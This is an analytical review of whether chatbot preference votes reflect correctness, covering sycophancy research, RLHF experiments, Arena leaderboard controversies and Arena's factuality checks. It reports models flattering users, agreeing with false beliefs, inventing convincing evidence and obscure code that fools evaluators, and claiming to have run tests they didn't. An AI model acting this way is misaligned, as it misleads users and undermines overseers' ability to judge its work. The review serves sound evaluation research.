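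One of the experiments also varied tone separately from agreement. Replies were either warm and informal or neutral and machine-like, and each kind could agree or disagree. Agreement had a clear effect on the quality ratings, but tone didn't. Agreement may therefore partly explain Arena's finding that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. However, most Arena prompts aren't about personal conflicts, and tone may matter more on other topics.

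Cheng and colleagues' results don't translate directly into votes, because each participant saw only one reply. An Arena voter would see both the flattering answer and the disagreeing one, and might be persuaded by the disagreeing answer or find it even more annoying by comparison. The study also had no neutral replies to compare, because people often took attempts at neutrality as approval. Finally, a Reddit verdict is a judgment about behavior rather than a fact that someone can look up.

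### Warm models and factual errors

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied models instead of raters. A developer who learns that people like friendly answers might train a chatbot to sound warmer and expect its accuracy to stay the same. To test that expectation, the researchers rewrote chatbot answers from real conversations in a warmer style, kept the content the same, and trained five models on the result. They then tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

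The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models, by an average of 7.4 percentage points, though the paper's summary gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. In the paper's example, a user says that he feels down and that he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model's reply corrects him, while the warm model's reply offers sympathy and agrees with him.

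Other explanations don't fit as well. Training three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same conversations left their accuracy about the same or better, so the extra training alone wasn't the cause. Warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only to 7.0 points. Warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on the knowledge test. A developer relying on those tests would probably have missed the problem.

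Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models pick up the link between warmth and agreement from human writing, in which people soften hard truths to protect a relationship. Cheng and colleagues showed that a writer can be warm without agreeing, since some of the replies in their study were friendly but still told people they were wrong. The models Ibrahim and colleagues trained didn't do this reliably. Rewarding warmth could therefore lower accuracy even if raters never favor a false claim over a true one.

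Training on human preferences doesn't fully explain why chatbots are sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured three families of open models at each stage of training and found that, on average, they were about as sycophantic before training on preferences as in their final versions. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users too much. Most of the models in these studies are now old, and Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), who reviewed the research up to October 1, 2026, in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, found few comparable measurements for the newest releases.

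### When a persuasive answer is more likely to be right

Truth and good evidence also persuade people. If right answers are usually more convincing than wrong ones, a vote for the more convincing answer is some evidence that it is correct. A rater who can't check either answer may therefore do well to trust the one that makes the better case.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people who had only an explanation to judge by distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.59. This suggests that a rater given one right answer and one wrong one, who picked whichever seemed more likely to be true, would be right 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The study compared answers to different questions, so the figure for two answers to the same question could differ.

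People could judge a model's answers better if its wording depended on how likely it was to be right. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit by reanalyzing their data, keeping only the cases in which the stated confidence happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones and at estimating the models' accuracy. Confident wording is therefore a valid cue when a model's wording is less confident for the answers it is likely to get wrong.

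This can still fail when raters compare two models. Suppose models X and Y are equally accurate on every question, getting 90% of the easy half right and 40% of the hard half. X's answers to the hard questions express uncertainty, while Y's always sound confident. Raters who prefer the more confident answer will pick Y on every hard question and split evenly on the easy ones. Y then wins 75% of the votes and leads by about 190 rating points, despite being no more accurate. X is the more useful model, because its users know which answers to check.

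Evidence is a good cue to correctness when false evidence is hard to produce or likely to be caught. A person who invents a statistic has to make it plausible and may lose their reputation if someone looks it up, but a language model can produce dozens of claims in seconds, and raters rarely check them. Raters could rely more on arguments if someone pointed out the false claims before they voted, which is the idea behind having two models debate each other.

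A chatbot's agreement is evidence that a user is right only if the chatbot might have disagreed. If users are right about 80% of the time, a chatbot that always agrees with them will also be right about 80% of the time, but they learn nothing from its agreement. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, mildly suggesting a wrong answer, with wording such as "I think the answer is…", lowered models' accuracy by up to 27%. When the researchers replied to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A user can get a more independent second opinion from such a model by asking the question before giving their own view.

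A cue that works for ordinary answers can become less reliable when developers select answers for their effect on people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one with the largest predicted effect. With open models, this moved opinions a further 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The reward model was trained on changes in people's opinions, so its training did not directly favor true claims over equally persuasive false ones.

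## What happens when models are trained or tuned to win votes

A developer who wants a higher preference score can train a model on votes, or make many versions and release the one that voters like best. In either case, researchers can run the coaching check that Cronbach and Meehl described by testing whether a model that wins more votes also gets more answers right.

### How much correctness selection buys

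Suppose an answer's rating is the sum of its correctness and its persuasiveness. The two are independent and follow bell curves, with variances of 1 and 4, so persuasiveness varies twice as widely (its standard deviation is 2). For an answer rated r points above average, the expected correctness is:

r × 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2r

When selection raises the rating by one point, correctness therefore rises by a fifth of a point on average, and persuasiveness by four-fifths. The table shows what happens when someone generates several answers and keeps the highest-rated one.

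| Answers to choose from | Gain in rating | Gain in persuasiveness | Gain in correctness | Gain in correctness if chosen for correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.01 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 3.95 | 3.16 | 0.79 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 4.49 | 1.12 | 2.51 |

Correctness improves, but by less than half as much as it could have. Treating the 3.95-point gain in rating as a gain in correctness overestimates the improvement fivefold. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

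Whether selecting for ratings improves correctness depends on how persuasiveness and correctness are related. If correct answers tend to be more persuasive (a correlation of 0.5), each one-point gain in rating comes with a 0.29-point gain in correctness. At a correlation of −0.5 there is no gain, and below that, selecting for ratings makes answers less correct. The evidence so far is mixed. Steyvers and colleagues found that people believed correct answers slightly more than wrong ones, while Hackenburg and colleagues found that more persuasive models were often less accurate.

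Unlike choosing among finished answers, training can also change what a model is able to write. If the right answer is too hard for the model to find, training can still raise its ratings by teaching it to argue more persuasively for wrong answers.

### An experiment on misleading answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF leads models to mislead real people. It distinguishes three rewards. The true reward is whether an answer is correct, the human reward is whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the training reward is an automatic imitation of that person's judgment.

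The experiments used two tasks with verified labels. In QuALITY, a reading test with passages of around 5,000 tokens, the model chose between two answers to each question and argued for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, it wrote a program that counted as correct only if it passed every unit test (34 on average). The models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024.

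For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models: a general one trained on 38,716 Arena votes, and a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of arguments about questions like those in the task. For programming, they first watched how people checked code. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' judgments, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

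The human judges were better equipped to judge correctness than most raters. The 35 people who judged the reading answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and they could consult the passage during the three minutes they had for each answer. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run it on their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct judgments. For each task, they judged answers to 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which answers came from the trained model.

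| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct. The researchers calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise in this rate. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance.

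The evaluators were still making an effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on reading answers from before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540). Before training, a wrong reading answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, wrong answers argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. One answer made up statistics about the economic benefits of free academic journals, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

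After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that an evaluator wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its layout was clear enough for evaluators to find the mistake.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the misleading answers.

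### What the training code left out

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ran the original study's published code for the reading task with the general reward. As in the original study, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models had learned to give the same letter, A or B, on about 98% of questions. The published starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

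They found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and for about 86–88% of the examples they didn't. The reward models were given only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without any of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for matching the text. In the selection example, this would be like giving correctness a weight close to zero.

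Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup by giving the full story to both the chatbot and the reward model, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and having the chatbot give its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

They also tried the new model and instructions with the stories cut and hidden again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text clearly mattered. But accuracy no longer fell as it had in the original setup, even though both flaws were back, so the newer model or the new instructions must have played some part. In their summary, they attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing information, which this result doesn't support.

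Chandna and colleagues had a small academic computing budget and didn't repeat the human study, so it is unknown how often the repaired model's wrong answers would fool people. They also didn't rerun the reading task with the task-specific reward, although that reward model had the same flaw. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off roughly 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. They didn't retrain the programming model, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

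In reply, Wen's team said that they had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model on purpose. People can't check a long article in a few minutes, so a reward model without the article imitates realistic supervision. They added that popular training software often truncates text, and that many companies can't afford to train on long inputs. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these choices. (An appendix table does list the inputs without a story, but the text doesn't discuss what that means.)

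The reply defends the reward model's setup better than the chatbot's. Raters often judge claims they have no time to check, but a developer training a chatbot to answer questions about a story would normally let it read the story. The reading results therefore aren't good evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading, but they show that training on a reward that can't detect errors can produce wrong answers that careful people accept more often.

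The programming result is more credible because its reward reflected how evaluators actually checked programs, and most of the problem descriptions were complete. In the repaired reading experiment, by contrast, training made the answers more accurate when the model could find the right answer and the reward model could recognize it.

### A version made for voters

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), which gave an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. The Maverick that people could download was a different version. Arena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons and said that Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

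The experimental version of Llama 4 gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoji, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). It ranked second on Arena, or fifth with style control. The standard version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it a few days later. Meta denied training its models on test questions, but a company can tune a model to please voters without seeing the questions in advance.

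The Decoder noted that the differences in score between models were often marginal, so a drop of 30 places may reflect a small difference in score. Style control accounted for only three of those places. The rest may have come from features it didn't measure at the time, such as the cheerful tone that Arena later adjusted for, or from answers that were more useful. Meta hasn't said how it tuned the experimental version, and there is no published comparison of how often the two versions were correct. The episode is good evidence that tuning can move a model a long way up the rankings, but it doesn't show that the experimental version was less accurate.

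### Choosing the best of many versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 unreleased Meta models tested on Arena's main leaderboard before the Llama 4 launch, and 16 more on its leaderboard for images. Companies could see the scores of all their versions and publish only the best. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company with models on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models was appearing in fewer comparisons than its rivals.

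Part of the advantage of testing many versions is luck. Every score is an estimate, and the highest of 27 estimates is probably too high. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two confidence intervals overlapped. With a margin of about 20 points on each score, a gap of 17 is ordinary noise, but a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise every time.

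The two sides disagree more about how large this advantage is. Singh and colleagues write in one place that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points to the best score, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. Both figures come from simulations. LMArena objected that these results depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated that the advantage would be about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink to zero as new votes arrived.

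A rough calculation supports Arena's claim that luck has only a small effect on the top score. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high, or 2.25 standard errors.

But companies test different versions of a model, not identical copies. When Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them. This gap is harder to attribute to chance. LMArena argued that any sizable boost "has to come from substantial model improvements", and that helping companies find their best model is good.

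Fresh votes correct for a lucky score, but not for the persuasion confound. If one of 27 versions of a model wins because it sounds more cheerful, new voters will probably like it too, and its lead will last. It is the best version only if "best" means most popular. Arena's planned reform has the same limit. Arena said that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the score of every version tested and to limit how many a company could test at a time, suggesting a maximum of three.

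"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports an experiment in which three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model were trained in the same way, except that 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples came from Chatbot Arena. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, the copies' win rates against Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

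This comes close to the coaching check, since the preference result more than doubled and the exam result didn't improve. However, LMArena pointed out that an AI model, rather than people, judged Arena-Hard. The training may also have improved skills that MMLU doesn't test, such as writing code. Some of the improvement could also come from familiarity with the prompts, since 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts in Cohere's records reappeared word for word the next month.

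### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of user approval misleading a developer about its product. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

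User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had given the new version to a small number of users and compared their feedback and usage with other users'. The results looked good, as did most of its automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company decided the positive signals from users outweighed these doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

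The trial couldn't have been an independent check, because it measured roughly the same thing as the new training signal. If people like being flattered, a model trained on their approval will flatter them and also score well on a test of that approval. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over problems with a model's behavior even when user tests look good, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

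This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. The update combined several changes, including newer data and a revision to how the model uses stored information about a user. OpenAI published no experiment that separated their effects, and it said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem. A thumbs-up also differs from an Arena vote because it rates one answer from a model the user knows.

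### Does RLHF make models more sycophantic?

A theoretical paper from 2026 explains how votes could have this effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard formula for the ideal result of RLHF:

probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(βr)

Here r is the answer's reward, and β is how strongly training pushes the model toward high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model endorses it 20% of the time. If answers that endorse the belief score one unit higher than answers that correct it, and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by e, or about 2.7, which raises the endorsement rate to 40%. If the correcting answers score one unit higher instead, the rate falls to 8%. When endorsement is rewarded, a model that starts at 1% rises only to 2.7%, so training adds fewer percentage points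 of error to a model that already gives the right answer reliably.

Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score answers to factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and the correcting answers scored higher on the rest.

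They then had a model generate several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. With more answers to choose from, sycophancy increased on the questions where the reward favored agreement and decreased on the others. This is unsurprising, because they had used the same reward to sort the questions, though with a different model's answers.

The theory also shows how votes produce this lean. Its direction depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, so a few strong rejections of agreement can outweigh many mild preferences for it. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, and 5% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds are then slightly negative, so the reward will favor correction even though the agreeing answer gets most of the votes in nine of the ten comparisons.

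Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias toward agreement is worse when people judge answers to their own questions, as they do on Arena, because those people are more likely to share the mistake. They haven't tested this. Their formula also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization, which no real training run has.

Measurements of real models are mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma's team that optimizing Claude 2 more strongly against a preference model increased some kinds of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found that open models were already sycophantic before preference training. They compared three models on three tests, and preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This is compatible with the theory, which predicts increases on some questions and decreases on others.

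One of the largest increases in how often a model agreed with users' opinions came after preference training had ended. OLMo 3, a model with fully public training data, went from agreeing 81.8% of the time to 93.5% during its last stage of training. That stage rewarded answers that a program could verify, so votes can't have directly caused the increase.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reached a different conclusion about the same model, reporting that OLMo 3's sycophancy emerged during preference training. Training only on the preferred answers produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy, so much of the effect came from contrasting them with the rejected ones. The paper traces the behavior to a teacher model, whose tendency to agree carried over through neutral data. If this is right, preference training can make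 a model more sycophantic even when no rater has rewarded flattery.

The disagreement may come partly from measurement. In a common test, researchers ask a model a question, object to its answer and count how often it changes that answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this count mixes how much the objection sways the model with how firmly the model already held its answer. An objection that affects two models equally can change the answer of only the less certain one. Training after the initial stage changes how firmly models hold their answers far more than it changes how much objections sway them. One of the three tests that Yang and colleagues used counts changed answers in this way, so some of the differences they found between training stages may reflect how certain the models were.

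## Comparing votes with verified facts

Measuring how well votes track correctness requires checking the answers. Arena now uses AI to do this for a sample of its own votes. On July 14, 2026, it introduced a ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checks. The ranking covers text and search and is off by default.

### How Arena scores factuality

Arena draws a random sample of comparisons and breaks each answer into separate factual claims. It keeps only claims that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. For example, it would keep a claim about the US president's age, but not an opinion about the president's performance or a claim about the age of a character in a story the chatbot made up.

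A group of AI agents then searches the web for evidence on each claim and estimates the probability that it is true. Arena calibrates these estimates using claims it has already verified. For example, if the agents give some claims a 99% probability but only 90% of those claims are true, calibration changes 99% to 90%. This makes the probabilities right on average, but the agents can still be wrong about a particular claim.

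Next, Arena averages the probabilities for each answer, giving t_A and t_B, and turns the gap into a result:

A's factuality result = σ((t_A − t_B) / T)

The constant T determines how much a gap affects the formula's result. Arena chose T so that these results vary as much as human votes do. Unlike a vote, the formula can credit an answer with a fraction of a win.

Suppose that in the cake-pan vote, with invented probabilities and T set to 0.1, the winning answer, A, makes five claims. Four are almost certainly true, but the claim that the two pans are the same size gets a probability of 0.04, so the five average 0.78. The losing answer, B, makes three claims that average 0.93. A therefore gets σ(−1.5) = 0.18 of a win for factuality, and B gets 0.82.

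Finally, Arena finds the model strengths that best fit the votes and the factuality results together. It does this by minimizing a loss, a number that measures how badly the strengths fit the data:

loss = (1 − w) × vote loss + w × factuality loss + a small penalty

Both losses come from the Bradley–Terry model, and the penalty discourages extreme strengths. The factuality weight, w, is 25%. When a comparison has both a vote and a fact-check, the model in effect blends the two results. In the example, A won the vote despite its false claim, so its blended result is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.18, or about 0.80 of a win, which still puts it well ahead of the other answer.

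Consistent differences in factuality matter more. Suppose model X wins 55% of its votes against model Y, a lead of 35 rating points, but its average factuality result against Y is 0.35. The blended result is 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.50, which erases the lead. With T at 0.1, a factuality result of 0.35 requires a gap of about six percentage points in the average truth of the two models' claims.

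The 25% weight is Arena's judgment of how much factuality should count. Arena wanted to keep inaccurate models from ranking at the top without overriding people's preferences. It also warns that its fact-checking is "very pedantic".

### What the fact-checks found

By the launch, Arena had checked more than 2 million claims, 1.3 million of them from about 130,000 text comparisons. It rated 87% of the claims in text answers and 89% of those in search answers as true. Claims about law and government were the least accurate, which is worrying because few raters can judge them.

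Text answers had five checkable claims on average. If each claim independently has an 87% chance of being true, an answer with five claims has about a 50% chance of being entirely accurate (0.87 to the fifth power). But errors probably cluster in the answers to hard questions, so more than half of five-claim answers may be entirely accurate.

The small manual fact-check in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found at least one error in 9 of the 12 responses that made factual claims. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a number that was slightly off or a nonexistent book attributed to a real author, so a rater would have little reason to look them up.

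Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference and factuality scores, so a high preference score is poor evidence that a model's claims are more often true. For example, Anthropic's models were generally more popular, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply as Arena gave factuality more weight.

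Most of the models with the highest preference scores also lost points. Some of this is expected, because the leaders on one measure usually do less well on another measure only loosely related to it. These losses don't show that developers tuned the models to win votes.

The weak correlation also doesn't show that raters ignore accuracy. Raters may reward a model for solving a problem or answering the question fully, and neither raises the share of its claims that are true. A model that makes few claims can have a high factuality score and still be unhelpful.

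Arena's data offers some support for the argument that preference scores are rising partly because models are becoming more persuasive. Preference scores have climbed at nearly every company, but only OpenAI's models have become steadily more factual. Google's and Anthropic's factuality scores stayed about level over the year before the launch. However, newer models are also better at coding and mathematics, which could win them votes without changing their factuality scores. To show that persuasion is responsible, researchers would need evidence that newer models win more often when they are wrong.

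### Answers without claims

Many answers contain nothing to check. Arena treats them as follows:

| Which answers make checkable claims | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| Both | Calculated from the gap in average truth |
| Only one, and its claims are true overall | Tie |
| Only one, and its claims are false overall | Loss for the answer with the claims |
| Neither | None, so only the vote counts |

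Under these rules, an answer without claims can never lose on factuality, so even a detailed, accurate answer can only tie with a refusal. If only factuality counted, a model could do very well by making no claims. Arena relies on votes to prevent this, and some evidence suggests they would. In one experiment in *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), 273 of 400 people preferred a false answer to a true but uninformative one.

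That result is also a reason to worry about votes, because voters who penalize a chatbot for saying "I don't know" can end up rewarding it for inventing an answer. Many of the people who chose the falsehood could apparently recognize what was true, since 85% of them responded correctly when the researchers asked them to verify sentences from it.

Under these rules, the same mistake can also affect the score very differently depending on the competing answer. The cake-pan answer got only 0.18 of a win against a more accurate answer, but it would probably tie with a refusal because four of its five claims are true.

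Averaging also lets a model raise its score by adding obvious facts without correcting its mistakes. If the cake-pan answer included five such facts, each with a probability of 0.97, its average would rise from 0.78 to about 0.88 and its factuality result from 0.18 to 0.37. Its advice about the pans would be just as wrong. An average also ignores how serious each error is, so a wrong dose of medicine counts the same as a wrong middle name.

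### What the checker misses

Factuality, as Arena measures it, is only part of correctness. In 24% of the text comparisons, neither answer made a claim that Arena could check. Its method also doesn't test whether code works or whether a summary matches the document the user supplied. Arena gives the example of a chatbot that says it ran some tests when it didn't, which no web search could reveal.

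The checker also makes mistakes. Arena's announcement gives no error rate, but Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested a similar system in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* They generated pairs of long factual answers, added errors to one answer in each pair, and measured how often their search-based checker chose the other. The best versions chose it about 80% of the time. Non-expert human annotators called 18% of the pairs ties and were right in 77% of the rest, so the checker was only slightly better. It used models from 2024, so Arena's newer system is probably more accurate.

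The checker's systematic mistakes don't average out the way its random ones mostly do. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found answers containing "zombie statistics", false figures that even reputable sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica sometimes repeat. A checker that relies on the web may accept such a figure and penalize a model that gives the correct one.

Comparison with a separate test, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), would help show whether Arena's ranking has this problem. FACTS averages four tests of factuality, covering images, knowledge from memory, web search and faithfulness to a supplied text. If the same models do well on both rankings, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of Arena's checker.

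### Why better models make votes less informative

Even if raters could spot most errors, we would learn less about correctness from their votes as models improve. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. Exactly one of them is right on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of questions. On the other 82%, raters can't choose between the answers based on correctness. If each model were right only 60% of the time, exactly one would be right on 48% of questions.

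Now suppose model X is right 95% of the time and model Y 90%. When only one answer is right, raters choose it 65% of the time, and otherwise they choose at random. (The 65% is an assumption. It falls between the 59% implied by Wu and Aji's crowd ratings and the 77% that Findeis and colleagues measured.) X alone is right on 9.5% of questions and Y alone on 4.5%, so X's share of the votes is:

0.095 × 0.65 + 0.045 × 0.35 + 0.86 × 0.5 = 50.75%

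In this example, model X makes half as many mistakes as model Y, which gives it a lead of about 5 points. A style that wins 53% of votes between equally accurate models is worth about 21 points, so if Y has that style, it will rank above X.

The table repeats the calculation for other pairs of models. In each row, the better model makes half as many mistakes as the other.

| Accuracy of the two models | Questions where only one is right | Lead if raters spot the right answer 65% of the time | Lead if they always spot it |
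|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 44% | 21 points | 70 points |
| 90% and 80% | 26% | 10 points | 35 points |
| 95% and 90% | 14% | 5 points | 17 points |
| 99% and 98% | 3% | 1 point | 3 points |

If two models are correct 95% and 90% of the time, even perfect raters would give the better model a smaller lead than the style does. Small leads also take many votes to detect. Excluding a tie at 95% confidence takes about 17,000 votes between the two models when the lead is 5 points, and more than 400,000 when it is 1 point.

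Real models often fail on the same hard questions, so their answers differ in correctness even less often than the table suggests. This doesn't change the leads, which depend only on the accuracy gap and how well raters spot the right answer.

Harder questions can make votes more informative again, and Arena recommends its leaderboard of expert-level prompts for telling the best models apart. But the answers may also be harder to judge. If raters spot the right answer only 55% of the time, the lead in the first row falls from 21 points to 7.

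The calculation fits questions with a single right answer better than it fits long factual replies. If two replies each make five claims, and each claim independently has an 87% chance of being true, the replies will contain different numbers of false claims about 60% of the time. The replies therefore often differ in accuracy, but the difference a rater has to notice may be one wrong date in a page of text.

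### Evidence in favor of votes

Models that win more votes often do better on tests with verified answers. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) tested four Llama 2 chat models on 160 benchmarks and paid 2,104 people to compare the models' conversations with those of GPT-3.5. Scores on most benchmarks correlated strongly with people's preferences.

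The four models were different sizes of the same model, so almost anything that improves with size would produce such correlations. Four models would also fall in the same order on two unrelated measures one time in 24 by chance. The results were weakest for open-ended questions, one of the categories closest to factual correctness, where preferences were uncorrelated with most benchmarks.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test because model size can't explain its results. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and the researchers measured the chatbots' progress on 12 benchmarks. Visitors to a site like Arena also compared the chatbots' answers and voted on them. The table shows how closely several measures matched the ranking from those votes.

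| Measure | Rank correlation with votes |
|---|---|
| WildBench (an AI judge rates chat answers) | 0.95 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.82 |
| Typical length of a chatbot's answers | 0.78 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 0.77 |
| Overall progress on 12 benchmarks | 0.73 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 0.10 |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | −0.30 |

The correlations between votes and scores on SciCode and GPQA are good evidence that votes reflect correctness, since both tests have verified answers. But response length predicted the scores just as well, and with only ten chatbots, any correlation between −0.65 and 0.65 could be due to chance.

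The poor match with competition mathematics has several possible causes. Only about 12% of the visitors' questions were about mathematics. The chatbot with the best AIME score came eighth in the votes, but it sometimes reached its limit while still reasoning, before it answered, which gave raters good reason to dislike it regardless of its mathematical ability.

Huang and colleagues then gave each agent the votes on its own chatbot and three more days to improve it, a test similar to the coaching check. After adjustment for style, eight of the ten chatbots improved relative to a reference model in the votes, but benchmark results hardly changed. The gains in votes had no clear relationship with the gains on benchmarks (a correlation of −0.19).

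One chatbot gained 172 points in the votes as its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the longer answers may have been more helpful. Another gained 68 points while its benchmark results fell. Those results fell mostly because the chatbot had stopped giving answers in the format that the scoring programs expected, so irrelevant features can affect tests with verified answers too.

### Other comparisons with tests

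A correlation of about 0.7 between votes and a benchmark is not specific evidence that votes measure correctness, because models that are good at one task tend to be good at others. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories. Correlations are higher when a comparison includes models from different years, since, as Epoch AI points out, such models differ on almost any task.

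Researchers also use Arena to validate their own tests. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) reports a correlation of up to 0.70 between its private benchmark and Arena's ranking, and treats this as evidence that the benchmark captures real ability. *DR-Arena* (2026) reports 0.94 for an automated test of research agents that checks facts on the web, but that figure comes from only six models, and the two rankings differed by one swap. Two other tests of research ability correlated negatively with the same votes. A test that was validated against votes can't also be used as independent proof that the votes are valid.

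The correlation between test scores and Arena's ranking can depend on how researchers score the test. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 31 models and tried several scoring systems. Scores matched Arena's ranking best when a model could keep guessing until it was right and earned more credit for fewer guesses. The advantage over counting only correct first answers was greater for technical prompts. People may value a model's ability to recover from its mistakes, which ordinary accuracy doesn't measure.

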